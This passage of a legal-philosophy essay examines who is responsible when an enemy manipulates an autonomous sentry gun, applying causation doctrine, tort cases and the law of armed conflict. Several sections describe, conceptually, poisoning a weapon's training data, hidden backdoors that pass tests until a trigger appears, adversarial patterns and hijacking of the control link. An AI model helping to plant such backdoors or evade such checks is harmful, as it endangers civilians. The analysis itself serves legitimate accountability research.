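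The result seems odd even where the conditions hold. The commander does the same thing with the same knowledge in every version, yet the principle would clear the commander if the enemy wanted civilians to die, but not if the enemy only wanted to sneak past. That makes some sense as a rule about whom to prosecute for a killing, because in the first case there is a murderer to prosecute. But it is hard to accept as a guide to how much blame the commander deserves, because it depends on the enemy's intentions, which the commander may never learn.

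### Whose act comes last?

In the textbook case, the second person acts last. The gang member arrives after the beating and fires the fatal shot. One of Moore's conditions is that the intervening person acts after the defendant. Honoré likewise contrasts a later intervention with a state of affairs that already exists. If someone punches a man with an unusually thin skull and kills him, the thin skull does not relieve the attacker of responsibility, however rare it is, because it was there before the punch.

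Autonomous weapons disturb this order. In the bag version, the commander switches on the gun, the agents hand out the bags, and then the gun fires. One could say that the enemy performed the last human act and the gun merely carried out a process. One could also say that the shots are the deployer's own act, which began when the commander switched on the gun and ended when the bullets hit. Defenders of the no-gap argument have reason to prefer the second description, since they trace every attack to the human who activated the weapon. But if the shots belong to the deployer, the enemy interfered during the deployer's act, not after it. A deployer can't comfortably claim both that its commanders are answerable for whatever the gun does and that the enemy acted only after those commanders had finished acting.

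Simester separates direct causation, an unbroken chain of physical effects, from indirect causation, where one person's act puts someone in the path of a separate process. On this account, no intervening act can cancel a direct cause. In one English case, a soldier stabbed another with a bayonet. The wounded man's bearers dropped him twice and a medical officer gave him the wrong treatment, but the wound was still bleeding when he died, so the attacker had killed him. In another case, the stab wound had largely healed when the hospital gave the patient a drug he was known not to tolerate, and the drug alone killed him.

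The takeover looks more like the case of the healed wound. Nothing the commander set up that morning, including the target profile and the model's training, helps explain why the bullets hit those twelve people. In the bag version, the gun does what the commander set it to do. Its firing is a continuing effect of the commander's act, much as the bleeding was of the stabbing.

A defender of the deployer could reply that switching on the gun only set a trap, and that the enemy pushed people into it. Simester's example of throwing someone in front of a train suggests that this reply doesn't help much. The thrower causes the death, but the moving train that kills the victim is also a cause. By the same reasoning, the enemy and the deployer can both be causes of the shoppers' deaths.

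Directly causing harm doesn't make a person guilty. The actor Michael Massee killed Brandon Lee on a film set when he fired a prop gun that had been wrongly prepared. Simester says that Massee caused the death but was not at fault. A commander who had every reason to trust the sentry gun may be in the same position. If so, the defence is that the commander did nothing wrong, and that defence would work equally well if the pattern on the bags had been an accident.

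The order of events matters most in the poisoning version. If the act in question is fielding the new model, the corrupted data is a pre-existing condition, like the thin skull, so the enemy's act doesn't come between the fielding and the harm. Premise 4 is then false, and the argument fails whatever the enemy intended.

Whether the enemy's act counts as an intervening one, though, depends on which of the deployer's acts is at issue. The deployer mounted the gun a year ago, stored the footage somewhere the enemy could reach, retrained the model, approved it and switched it on. If the complaint is that the footage was stored carelessly, the enemy's relabelling was a later and deliberate intervention, and the argument can proceed. If the complaint is that the officer approved the model without testing it on handcarts, the relabelling had already happened, so it can't have intervened between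 the approval and the harm.

A backdoor can restore the textbook order, because the enemy acts a second time when it shows the trigger.

In the bag version, if the agents hand out the bags at dawn and the commander switches on the gun an hour later, the enemy has acted first. If the commander switches it on before dawn, the enemy acts second. It is hard to believe that the commander's blame for twelve deaths depends on this order. The timing may be useful to a court that needs a clear rule, but it is probably a proxy for what each side knew and could still control when it acted.

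### Innocent agency

If the enemy acted before the deployer, the deployer's act might relieve the enemy of responsibility. The officer who approved the poisoned model and the commander who switched it on both acted voluntarily, so theirs may be the intervening act.

A person's act doesn't relieve an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility if that person didn't know what they were doing. Suppose a doctor who wants to kill a patient fills a syringe with poison and tells a nurse that it is medicine. If the nurse gives the injection and the patient dies, the doctor is the murderer. Lawyers call the nurse an innocent agent, meaning a person whom someone else uses to commit a crime without that person knowing it.

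English judges have said much the same about deceived people in general. In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for someone who then injected himself and died. The court's reason was that the user had made a free and informed choice. In the judgment as Simester quotes it, however, the court recognised exceptions for duress, necessity, deception and mistake. Honoré agrees that someone who deceives another person would naturally count as causing what that person then does.

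The enemy uses the soldier as an unwitting instrument in the guard version, and the officer and the commander in the poisoning version. The gun needs no special doctrine because it is an object, and people have always used objects to kill. The bag version is particularly nasty because the shoppers unknowingly carry the means of their own deaths.

In *Field*, an English case that du Bois-Pedain discusses, a man encouraged his victim to drink large amounts of whisky, hoping that it would kill him. The trial judge told the jury that the victim's choice to drink wasn't informed unless he knew that the whisky was meant to cause his death. Du Bois-Pedain finds this strange, because the victim knew he was drinking whisky. The appeal court compared him to a weak swimmer who goes out to sea because a false friend has promised to help if anything goes wrong. Du Bois-Pedain agrees that the lie conceals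 a real danger in the swimmer's case. The officer who approves the poisoned model resembles the swimmer more than the drinker, because the officer knows neither the enemy's purpose nor what the model will do when it detects a handcart.

Suppose instead that a technician tells the officer that someone has relabelled the handcarts, and the officer approves the model anyway because an inspection is due. The officer's decision is now informed and reckless, so under Hart and Honoré's principle it could remove responsibility from the enemy who corrupted the data, even though the enemy wanted exactly these deaths. Few people would accept that, which is some evidence against the principle.

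An "innocent" agent can still be careless. A nurse who ignored a poison label on the bottle would be careless, but would still be the doctor's instrument. Alldridge, a scholar of criminal law, describes a broad theory of such cases in *Innocent Agency* (1990). Under this theory, the trial of the person behind the scenes is about that person's guilt, and the guilt of the person who physically does the deed is incidental. The enemy can therefore be guilty of killing the shoppers whether or not the officer who approved the model was careless. For the same reason, the enemy's use of the officer doesn't show that the officer took enough care.

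Simester reaches a similar result for failures to act. A poisoner's victim reaches hospital, where a doctor makes the right diagnosis but forgets to give the antidote. The doctor's omission can't break the chain from the poison to the death, because failing to break that chain is what the doctor did wrong. Both the poisoner and the doctor cause the death. If the officer should have tested the model on handcarts and didn't, that failure makes the officer responsible too, without reducing the enemy's responsibility. Hart and Honoré disagree. They think an omission can sometimes be an intervening act.

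### Does a free act break anything?

So far the objections concern whether the enemy's act meets the conditions. Premise 5 would be false if meeting them made no difference.

Moore argues that it is bad metaphysics to say a choice can cut a causal chain. As Simester sets out the argument, people choose for reasons, and reasons can be causes. Choices therefore have causes like everything else, and can't be the fresh starts that Kadish's argument requires. If the enemy prints misleading bags because there is a sentry gun to mislead, the gun is one of the causes of that decision. Moore accepts that an effect can fade with distance, like ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. The commander's contribution might be weak after the hackers have spent a month breaking into the control link. But this fading is a matter of degree and doesn't depend on whether anybody acted freely.

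The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that whether hitting someone caused that person's death depends on what the world is like, not on what the attacker wanted or believed. Her example concerns the intentions of the person who acts first, but the point also applies to someone who intervenes later. A laser has the same effect on the gun's camera whether the fighters holding it want shoppers to die or would be horrified if they did. So if the commander's act is a cause of the deaths when the fighters want them, it is also a cause when they don't.

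Simester agrees that choices have causes but thinks this leaves open the important question of whether one particular person caused another's choice. Someone who drops a ping-pong ball into a turbulent stream doesn't control which of two channels it enters, because too many other currents push it about. An adult's decision is usually like that, with so many influences behind it that merely providing an opportunity doesn't cause it. But other people's reactions are often predictable, and Simester concedes that predictable reactions could count as effects if causation were the only concern.

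Simester therefore defends the rule on grounds of fairness, because nobody should have the power to deliberately turn another person into a criminal. In one English case, an estate agent lawfully put up a "For Sale" board on a property. A competitor then put up another, and having two boards was an offence. The House of Lords quashed the first agent's conviction. The argument works well for commanders, since without some such rule an enemy could make any officer a war criminal by handing out shopping bags. But Simester says that the argument has less force when the issue is compensation. It is also most persuasive for someone who, like the estate agent, had done nothing wrong, whereas a commander who fielded the gun without testing it had done wrong before the enemy arrived.

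Alexander (2011), in *Michael Moore and the Mysteries of Causation in the Law*, argues that Moore's own theory doesn't resolve the standard puzzles either, and that treating causation as a matter of degree has counterintuitive results. So those who reject Hart and Honoré's principle have no agreed replacement for it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed an alternative, which du Bois-Pedain adopts. The more "expectable" the second person's behaviour is, the less likely it is to break the link, even if it is voluntary. That would count against a deployer who could have foreseen the interference.

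Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues against the moral version of the principle without relying on Moore's metaphysics. Blomberg compares two killings. In the first, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and shoots him, with a 0.8 probability that the shot will kill him. In the second, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the man Omar loved, and that Omar believes the death was an accident. He tells Omar the truth, expecting with the same probability of 0.8 that Omar will kill Mouzone. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides to act on it and shoots Mouzone.

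On this argument, Stringer directly controls only his own decisions and bodily movements, such as bending a finger or moving his lips. We blame him for a death because his movement caused it in roughly the way he intended and foresaw, and this holds whether the movement causes the death through a bullet or through Omar. Omar is also fully to blame, but that doesn't reduce Stringer's blame. So Stringer is as much to blame for the killing when he tells Omar the truth as when he pulls the trigger, though Blomberg knows of no legal system that would convict him for telling the truth.

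Someone might object that Omar is much less reliable than a gun, since he might notice a police car outside Mouzone's house and go home. Blomberg replies that reliability matters mainly because it helps people foresee results. A killer who used an absurdly complicated contraption would be just as guilty if it worked as planned. Blomberg cites the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's 1985 article *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* to support the view that the first person's responsibility depends on whether they could intend and foresee the path to the harm. Blomberg also cites Zimmerman against the assumption that there is a fixed amount of blame, so that any blame assigned to the enemy reduces the deployer's share.

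The argument assumes that people can deserve blame for outcomes that depend partly on luck. Anyone who thinks we deserve blame only for what we directly control would reject the argument, but would also have to deny that Stringer, when he shoots Mouzone, deserves blame for Mouzone's death.

Blomberg's argument counts more against the enemy than against the deployer. An enemy who forges the guard's order or corrupts the footage intends the deaths and expects other people's acts to cause them. On Blomberg's view, that enemy is fully to blame, however freely the guard or the officer acted. Another of Blomberg's cases, in which Stringer fools Omar with fabricated evidence, is nearly the same as the guard version. Blomberg notes that German courts could convict both men of murder under a doctrine called the perpetrator behind the perpetrator.

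A deployer doesn't intend the deaths, so the argument for full blame doesn't apply. But Blomberg thinks it plausible that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's free wrongdoing can be to blame for it, though less than fully. If so, the enemy's freedom alone can't excuse the deployer. The deployer may still have an excuse, for example that nobody could have known about the attack, but it would have to rest on what the deployer knew and did.

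### Whether the enemy also wrongs the deployer

Most of this literature is about whether the second person's act makes the first person's conduct less bad. Bazargan-Forward leaves that open and asks whether it makes the second person's conduct worse.

Bazargan-Forward compares two cases. In the first, an employee of a construction company carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. In the second, the employee forgets to lock the parking brake on a night when forecasters expect a gale, and the wind pushes the bulldozer into something. The employee is careless and may owe compensation in both cases, but only the vandal wrongs the employee.

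The vandal takes a bigger risk than the employee, which is the obvious reason for thinking worse of the vandal. If leaving the keys out creates a 10% chance that someone will take the bulldozer, and whoever takes it has an 80% chance of wrecking something, the employee's act carries an 8% risk and the vandal's an 80% risk. But the second act isn't always the riskier one, as Bazargan-Forward shows with an example from a referee. Suppose one person's act creates a 95% chance that a dangerous character will take advantage of it and a 5% chance that a fairly harmless one will. The dangerous character would cause harm 95% of the time, and the harmless one 5% of the time. The first act then carries a 90.25% risk of harm through the dangerous character and 0.25% through the harmless one. (The paper misprints the second figure as 0.0025%, but 5% of 5% is 0.25%.) If the harmless character turns up,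 the second act carries only a 5% risk, far less than the first. Similarly, a commander who fields a gun that dozens of hostile groups could break into may create more risk than any single group that tries.

Bazargan-Forward gives a different reason for thinking worse of the vandal. By leaving the keys, the employee gives the vandal an opportunity but can't make the vandal take it, while the vandal can decide whether the employee's carelessness contributes to a theft. By driving off, the vandal uses the employee's act for a purpose the employee rejects, and makes the employee answerable for damage that the employee may have to pay for. This wrongs the employee as well as the property's owner, which the wind can't do.

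The takeover version fits this well. The hackers use the commander's gun for a killing that the commander would have tried hard to prevent, and may leave the commander answerable for it. The bag and poisoning versions fit too. The blinding version doesn't, because the fighters aren't using the gun for anything and would have preferred it to stop working.

A careless deployer can truthfully say that the enemy wronged it too, but it still owes the victims compensation. Bazargan-Forward says that if the vandal escapes, the people whose property was damaged have a moral right to demand compensation from the careless employee. Families in the market town would be even less likely to get anything from the enemy's hackers, and they could likewise turn to the deployer if it was careless.

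Bazargan-Forward also concludes that defensive force may be easier to justify when it spares a careless enabler from becoming answerable for the harm. Suppose the only way to prevent some harm is to break the wrongdoer's wrist, and the harm alone isn't quite serious enough to justify this. The added benefit to the enabler might then be enough to justify it. That benefit could matter when the damage is minor, but with twelve lives at stake, the commander's interest in not becoming answerable adds very little to the case for stopping the hackers.

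The claim that the enabler is wronged sounds least plausible when the enabler has been outrageously careless. Bazargan-Forward imagines someone who gets rid of a gun collection by throwing the guns out of a car window in a high-crime neighbourhood. A criminal picks one up and murders somebody. It seems absurd for the person in the car to feel wronged. Bazargan-Forward answers that the criminal has wronged this person, but that the person has no standing to complain because complaining would be hypocritical. Similarly, if a commander had left the autonomous gun's control link on its factory password, the hackers would have wronged the commander, but the commander would have no standing to reproach them.

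## Foreseeable interference and the scope of the risk

In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's front door unlocked and a thief got in. England's Court of Appeal held that the decorator had to pay for what was stolen, even though the thief acted freely, because the decorator had a duty to take reasonable care to keep thieves out and had failed to guard against "the very thing that in fact happened". A commander who leaves a sentry gun's control link on its factory password is in a similar position, since the purpose of changing the password is to keep intruders out.

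This is the main limit on the defence that the enemy's deliberate act breaks the causal link between the deployer and the harm. Someone who accepts this limit can agree that the enemy acted freely and wanted the shoppers dead, and still hold the deployer responsible for leaving the weapon open to interference.

### The rule in American law

According to *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, an article in the Tulane Law Review, first-year law students typically doubt that a merely negligent person should ever be liable when someone else's crime directly caused the harm, and would rather hold the criminal responsible.

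American courts often hold the negligent person liable as well. They rely heavily on the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practising lawyers, sets out the law of civil wrongs. Under *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302*, conduct can be negligent because of what a third person will foreseeably do. *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility* (Wright, 2003) quotes section 448, under which someone whose carelessness merely created an opportunity for a third person's crime is normally not liable for the resulting harm, unless they realised, or should have realised, that the opportunity was likely to arise and that somebody might take it.

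Section 449 fits the decorator more closely. As H2O's *Proximate Cause*, part of an online casebook, summarises the rule, a crime doesn't end liability if the likelihood of such an act is what made the conduct negligent. The Third Restatement drops the older language of "superseding causes" but reaches much the same results. H2O's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)* gives the basic rule, section 29, which limits liability to harms "that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". Lawyers call this range of harms the scope of the risk, and section 34 applies the same limit when another person's independent act also helped to cause the harm.

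To apply the rule, a court identifies what the defendant did carelessly and which possible harms made it careless, then checks whether the actual harm was one of them. In Moore's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dropping a can of nitroglycerin is careless because the can may explode. If it instead cuts a person's toe and the person bleeds to death, the death falls outside the risk that made dropping the can careless.

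For the sentry gun, the result depends on which careless act the families complain about. Leaving the factory password in place is careless because hackers may take over the gun, so deaths in a takeover fall within the risk. Deaths that occur because printed bags fool the gun's model fall outside that risk, since a better password wouldn't have made the model any harder to fool.

Courts have applied this reasoning to serious violence. Wright describes a Virginia case from 1921 in which a railway negligently carried a nineteen-year-old woman almost a mile past her stop. Two men raped her as she walked back at night through an unsettled area. The court held that the railway's negligence was a legal cause of the rape, because an attack was foreseeable. A Colorado appeals court took a similar view in a case about a man hurt while rescuing a taxi driver. The state's supreme court describes that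 ruling in an opinion published by the Colorado Judicial Branch (2024), and its account requires both that the crime be foreseeable and that the harm be within the scope of the risk.

Courts have sometimes been less willing to treat crime as foreseeable. In a Kentucky case from 1910, a railway's tank car derailed and spilled petrol in the streets. Three hours later, a man named Duerr lit a match and ignited the vapour, and the explosion threw the plaintiff out of bed. Duerr claimed he was lighting a cigar, but witnesses had heard him suggest setting the petrol on fire. The court held that the railway would be liable if Duerr had been careless but not if he had been malicious, because malice was too unexpected. In 1991, another Kentucky court rejected any general rule that a crime relieves the first wrongdoer of liability.

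### A stolen yacht, an oil tap and an empty cinema

English judges have faced the same problem. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), three officers took a group of young offenders to an island in Poole Harbour and went to bed instead of watching them. Seven of the boys took a yacht and ran it into another one. The House of Lords held that the Home Office, which employed the officers, could be liable to the second yacht's owner. Boys leaving the island would need a boat, so damage to another vessel was "the very kind of thing" that the officers should have seen as likely, in words the Court of Appeal quoted in *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981).

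In *Lamb*, a council's contractors broke a water main and damaged a house. About a year later, squatters moved into the empty building and did extensive further damage. The trial judge thought squatting was foreseeable, but that nobody familiar with the house and the area would have called it likely. The judge therefore held that the council didn't have to pay for the squatters' damage, and the Court of Appeal upheld the result.

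The House of Lords considered a case of sabotage in *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998). A company kept diesel in a tank in a yard that drained into a river. A barrier around the tank would have contained a spill, but the company had bypassed it with a pipe to a drum outside, and the tap had no lock. In March 1995, someone opened the tap and all the diesel escaped. The court never established who did it. Some local people opposed the company's business, and a public inquiry into a disputed footpath was due to open the next day. The Crown Court upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution because the company should have foreseen interference as "an ever-present possibility" and fitted a proper lock.

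The company argued that whoever opened the tap had caused the spill, but the Lords upheld the conviction. According to Estates Gazette's *Empress Car Co (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority*, they asked whether the stranger's act was a normal fact of life or something extraordinary. A normal act doesn't relieve the company of liability, even if nobody could have foreseen it. InforMEA's *Environment Agency (Formerly National Rivers Authority) (Respondent) v. Empress Car Co. (Albertillery)* (1998) explains that judges must use common sense about what happens in the locality. By that standard, enemy sabotage near a front line is a normal fact of life.

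*Empress* is a weak basis for blaming a commander, though, because the offence didn't require fault. When the Lords quashed the conviction of the man who had prepared a heroin syringe, they also said that *Empress* hadn't laid down general rules about causation.

An occupier won in *Smith v Littlewoods Organisation Ltd* (1987). Littlewoods had bought a cinema in Dunfermline to replace with a supermarket. Five weeks later, vandals started a fire there that damaged a nearby café and left a church beyond repair. Some local people had seen youngsters at the cinema, but nobody had told Littlewoods or the police. Lord Griffiths said that only a 24-hour guard was likely to have prevented the fire, and that requiring one for empty buildings would be "an intolerable burden" in all but the most exceptional circumstances. He added that foreseeing damage isn't enough to make someone liable for it.

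A sentry gun resembles the oil company's tank in that it is dangerous and its owner has reason to expect hostility. The oil company could have bought a lock, whereas Littlewoods had no warning and would have needed guards day and night to protect its empty building. For a sentry gun, how hard it is to prevent interference depends on the kind of manipulation. Changing a password takes almost no effort, but no army can test a gun against every pattern that somebody might print on a bag to deceive it.

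### When liability doesn't depend on fault

The law imposes strict liability for some dangerous things, but English law has traditionally let the defendant plead the act of a stranger. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), an Australian appeal to the Privy Council, someone deliberately blocked a washbasin on an upper floor and left the tap running. The water ruined a tenant's stock below, but the landlord was not liable. The defence fails if the defendant should have anticipated the stranger's act and guarded against it, so the defendant's carelessness can matter even under strict liability.

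Wright prefers a stricter rule, followed in only some US states, that someone who keeps an exceptionally dangerous thing is liable for its escape however unexpected the cause. Wright cites *Baker v Snell*, an English case from 1908 about a savage dog that its owner's employee set on a housemaid. The keeper could still avoid liability if something extraordinary happened after the dog got loose. The Second Restatement is more lenient about trespassing livestock, whose owner isn't strictly liable if a third person's unforeseeable act let the animals out.

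If courts treated the sentry gun like the savage dog, the deployer would owe the families compensation even if it couldn't have prevented the takeover and didn't deserve blame. One argument for this is that the deployer chose to put a dangerous thing beside a market whose customers gained nothing from it.

The European Union has adopted a related rule for defective products. Under Article 13 of its 2024 Product Liability Directive, a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the liability of a manufacturer whose product was defective. Recital 55, part of the directive's preamble, gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. A successful hack doesn't by itself prove that a product was defective, which broadly means less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Manufacturers also generally have a defence if scientific and technical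 knowledge wasn't advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market or enter service after that date.

This is only an analogy from civil law. The directive deals with claims against manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain, so it wouldn't make an army liable for using a gun it had bought. It excludes nuclear accidents that international conventions already cover and open-source software supplied non-commercially. It has no express exclusion for weapons, but its purpose is to compensate people harmed by defective products, and it provides no test for whether a commander is to blame or an attack was lawful.

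### Enemies, and how likely they are to succeed

The tort cases are analogies too, since US law, for example, bars claims against the government that arise from its forces' combatant activities in wartime. But their reasoning carries over to moral responsibility, and war makes it harder for a deployer to call interference unexpected. The Kentucky court found a fire started carelessly easier to foresee than one started maliciously, but beside an army's fuel dump, a malicious fire is at least as easy to foresee. According to a summary of *Smith v Littlewoods*, holding someone responsible for other people's acts requires a clear basis for anticipating them, and having an enemy is such a basis for anticipating sabotage.

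An enemy may be almost certain to attempt interference but unlikely to succeed. Suppose, using invented figures for the bag version, that there is a 90% chance the enemy tries printed patterns, a 30% chance it then gets a good enough copy of the model, a 20% chance the pattern works in a real street and an 80% chance enough shoppers take the bags. The chance of all four is about 4%. Lord Griffiths made a similar point about the cinema. The claimants' lawyer had added one foreseeable possibility to another until a fire seemed probable, and Lord Griffiths said the argument reminded him of the prince who lost a kingdom for want of a horseshoe nail.

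A commander with one gun might reasonably call that outcome unlikely. But an army with a hundred such guns in different towns, each facing the same risk, should expect about four massacres. The argument that the harm was likely is therefore much stronger against the ministry that bought the guns than against any officer who switched one on.

### What exactly must the deployer foresee?

Whether a harm falls within the scope of a risk depends largely on how one describes the risk. Honoré imagines someone who wrongfully blocks a path, forcing a walker to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker falls in, the harm is clearly within the risk. Honoré asks whether being deliberately thrown in by a passer-by is a different risk from falling in.

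Similarly, one could require the deployer to foresee only that the enemy would try to interfere, or also to foresee the kind of manipulation, the danger to civilians or the exact trick. The table shows whether the deployer would be responsible for the deaths, assuming it neglected a reasonable precaution that would have prevented them.

| Version | If it need only foresee some manipulation | If it must foresee this kind | If it must foresee the danger to civilians | If it must foresee the exact trick |
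|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it should have known of the flaw the hackers used |
| Bag | Yes | Probably, for a gun fielded today | Probably | No |
| Blinding | Yes | Yes | Only if it should have known that a dazzled gun keeps firing | Probably |
| Poisoning | Yes | Yes, if outsiders could reach the footage | Yes | No |
| Guard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Holding the deployer responsible whenever it should have foreseen some kind of manipulation seems too harsh. Because it should have expected jamming, it would also be responsible for harm caused by the printed bags. The only precaution against every kind of manipulation is to leave the gun switched off.

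Holding the deployer responsible only if it could have foreseen the exact trick seems too lenient, since an enemy could free the deployer from responsibility just by being inventive. Armies have used passwords against forged orders for centuries, so the deployer could probably foresee a fake radio message but not a bag with a particular pattern. Oddly, it would then be responsible for the guard's mistake but not the gun's, even though the gun is the newer and less familiar risk.

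Wright says American courts usually ask whether the general type of interference was foreseeable, and criticises a 1942 Mississippi decision for going into "absurdly minute details". In that case, an oil company's negligence had started a fire at a filling station. A woman in a café across the street ran to pick up her small son, tripped over a misplaced chair and later miscarried. The court found for the company because the company couldn't have foreseen a chair that the woman herself hadn't noticed.

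It is also practical to ask about the kind of manipulation, because precautions tend to work against a whole kind. A second type of sensor can expose many different printed patterns, and restricting access to the footage makes any relabelling harder. A deployer that could foresee printed patterns therefore had a reason to add the sensor, even if it could not foresee which pattern or object the enemy would use.

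The kinds of interference that count as foreseeable change over time. A commander in 2010 could hardly have been expected to foresee shopping bags that a computer would mistake for rifles, but since the MIT turtle, claiming not to have foreseen this is a much weaker excuse. The deployer could still point out that none of the outdoor tests described earlier tried to make a detector see a weapon that wasn't there, though this is a better argument that the attack was unlikely than that no one could have thought of it.

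The deployer might foresee printed patterns but expect the enemy to use them only to hide its fighters. That expectation is most plausible if the shoppers are the enemy's compatriots, because people don't normally expect an army to arrange the deaths of those it is supposed to protect. But civilian deaths can turn people against an occupier, as Kwik's fictional massacre illustrates. A deployer that understood this motive should have foreseen attacks on civilians too.

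In the blinding version, a deployer that considered lasers probably worried that fighters would use them to get past the gun. Suppose the depot stores fuel near homes, so leaving the cameras unprotected was careless towards the neighbours because saboteurs might start a fire. Fighters then dazzle the cameras, and the gun shoots twelve shoppers. Under the Third Restatement's rule, the deployer can argue that it is not liable for the shootings because they did not result from the risk of fire that made its conduct careless.

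Wright rejects this matching of harms to risks and holds that it is enough that a foreseeable risk came about and the harm resulted from it before the danger had passed, whatever form the harm took. The fighters exploited the unprotected cameras and the shoppers died as a result, so on this view the deployer would be responsible for their deaths.

Wright also distinguishes people who exploit a danger from people who are trying to escape it. Courts following the Restatement ask what the defendant could have foreseen at the outset when someone exploits the danger. If the person was trying to escape, the courts review the events step by step in hindsight, which makes each reaction look less surprising. This hindsight test would count against a deployer whose enemy jams a drone just to stay alive. It fits the fighters with lasers less well, because they are both exploiting the danger and trying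 to escape it.

Under the Second Restatement, something set in motion earlier, such as the poisoning, can still count as intervening if it first takes effect after the defendant has lost control and the defendant neither knew nor should have known about it. The order of events then matters less than whether the deployer should have discovered the corrupted labels.

The deployer might be responsible for the handcart deaths even if it had no reason to expect poisoning. If people push handcarts past the depot every day, the tests should have included handcarts, because any newly trained model might misclassify them. The officer was then careless to leave them out, regardless of what the enemy did, and the deaths are the kind of harm that made the omission careless.

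Moore would object that this ignores how the harm came about. In one of his examples, a man sets a bomb beside a prison wall, knowing that it will kill a guard, and lights the fuse. The fuse goes out, and a stranger relights it for fun. Under the usual doctrines of intervening causation, the first man didn't legally cause the guard's death, even though he foresaw exactly that harm. Moore concludes that matching harms to risks can't replace a test of causation. But an officer whose job was to check the model before anyone used it is more like the decorator than the bomber. A proper check would have protected the shoppers whether the bad labels came from an enemy or a tired contractor.

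### Does the deployer then answer for everything?

In war, a deployer can nearly always foresee that the enemy will try to fool its weapons. If foreseeable interference never relieves the deployer of responsibility, the deployer seems to be responsible for every death that enemy trickery causes. That looks unfair to an army that took every reasonable precaution. It would also reward the enemy for cheating, because more frequent cheating would be more foreseeable and so would make the deployer responsible for more of the enemy's crimes.

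This argument leaves out carelessness. In negligence, the rule applies only to someone who took too little care, and Lord Griffiths said explicitly that foresight isn't enough. A deployer that took reasonable care against printed patterns isn't negligent merely because one of them deceived the weapon. But reasonable care is a stricter standard for someone with a loaded gun than for the owner of an empty cinema, as in *Littlewoods*, so that case can't set the standard for an army.

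The carelessness must also have contributed to the harm. Wright's first limit rules out liability for harm that would have happened without any wrongful conduct. Suppose the commander never changed the factory password, but the hackers got in through an undiscovered flaw in the radio that would have let them past any password. In that case, the commander's carelessness didn't lead to the deaths.

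Responsibility is harder to assign when the trick is undetectable. A backdoored model can pass every reasonable test until the enemy shows it the trigger, so the deployer wasn't careless in testing the gun. Critics can reply that armies know such backdoors exist, so it was careless to field a gun whose model nobody could fully check. If they are right, every death from a hidden backdoor falls within the risk, and the deployer is responsible for all of them. Critics who think the gun should never have been fielded will accept this, but anyone who thinks fielding it was reasonable has to find a narrower fault to hold the deployer responsible.

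Holding the deployer liable doesn't reduce the enemy's liability. The thief in *Stansbie* was still guilty of theft. In *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority*, Lord Hoffmann explained that the common-sense answer to a question about causation depends on why someone is asking. A prosecutor can hold the enemy responsible for murdering the shoppers, and the families can also hold the deployer responsible for failing to protect the gun. The enemy can still gain a perverse advantage, however, because more cheating obliges the deployer to take more care, which costs money and may force it to switch some guns off.

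The guard version helps test these replies. Any army that posts a guard knows that an enemy may forge orders. Few people would blame the army for the deaths if it had trained the guard and provided a way to verify messages, and an exceptional forger defeated both, but many would if the guard had no way to check who was on the radio. The same rule produces both judgements, so it doesn't make an army responsible every time a soldier is deceived, and it need not do so for autonomous weapons either.

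The precautions differ, however. An army can rely partly on a guard's own judgement, but an autonomous gun has none, so the army has to compensate with other sensors, a human check or a narrower field of fire. After a forged message fools one guard, the others can hear about it the same day and start questioning similar messages, while other guns that run the same model stay just as easy to fool until someone updates or withdraws them.

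## When the enemy becomes the attacker in law

The law of armed conflict mainly governs what people must do before harm happens, whereas a court hearing a negligence claim decides who must pay for it afterwards. That law demands most from the attacker, who alone must follow the rules of proportionality and precautions in attack. If handing out printed bags counts as an attack, these duties fall on the enemy's agents.

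A side that isn't attacking has lighter duties. Additional Protocol I still requires it to distinguish civilians from fighters (Article 48), to take constant care to spare civilians (Article 57(1)) and to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations as far as it can (Article 58). But it doesn't have to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. According to Kwik, an enemy whose trick isn't an attack may not use it when the weapon will obviously strike people indiscriminately in a crowded street, but it doesn't have to consider whether a smaller or less certain harm would be excessive.

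Kwik worries that each side will call the other the attacker. The deployer can say that the enemy chose the victims, and the enemy can say that it only gave away bags and that the deployer's gun did the shooting. If each side believes in advance that the other is the attacker, neither takes the precautions the law requires of attackers.

### What counts as an attack

The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, and printing a bag is not a violent act. Lawyers faced the same difficulty with computer hacking, and most now judge an operation by its effects. *Scenario 27*, a legal exercise from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, describes a wide consensus that a cyber operation is an attack if one can reasonably expect it to kill or injure people or damage objects.

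CCDCOE concludes that a person who consciously does something, knowing that its effects will be violent, is at the very least attacking. It rejects two simpler tests. The first depends only on whether force struck somebody, which doesn't fit a definition that requires violence *against an adversary*, because that phrase implies some attitude on the attacker's part. The second requires a motive to cause harm, which would let anyone deny attacking by claiming a different motive.

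States disagree about whether disabling an object without breaking it counts as damage. Denmark, Israel and Peru count only physical damage, while France, Germany, Japan, several other states and the ICRC also count loss of function. They adopted these positions for cyber operations. If the wider view also applied to lasers, shutting down the sentry gun's cameras with a laser could be an attack on the gun, and the enemy would have to consider the risk to nearby shoppers first.

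### The Oslo Manual's rule on control

Dinstein and Dahl's *Oslo Manual on Select Topics of the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) comes closest to a written rule on hijacked weapons, though it records experts' views and doesn't bind states. Under Rule 45, a person who "wrests control" of a weapon becomes responsible for its later use, "in accordance with the degree and the duration of the control exercised". If hackers control the sentry gun for ten minutes, they are responsible for its use during that time and must follow the same rules as any other attacker. If they act for a state, the state is also responsible.

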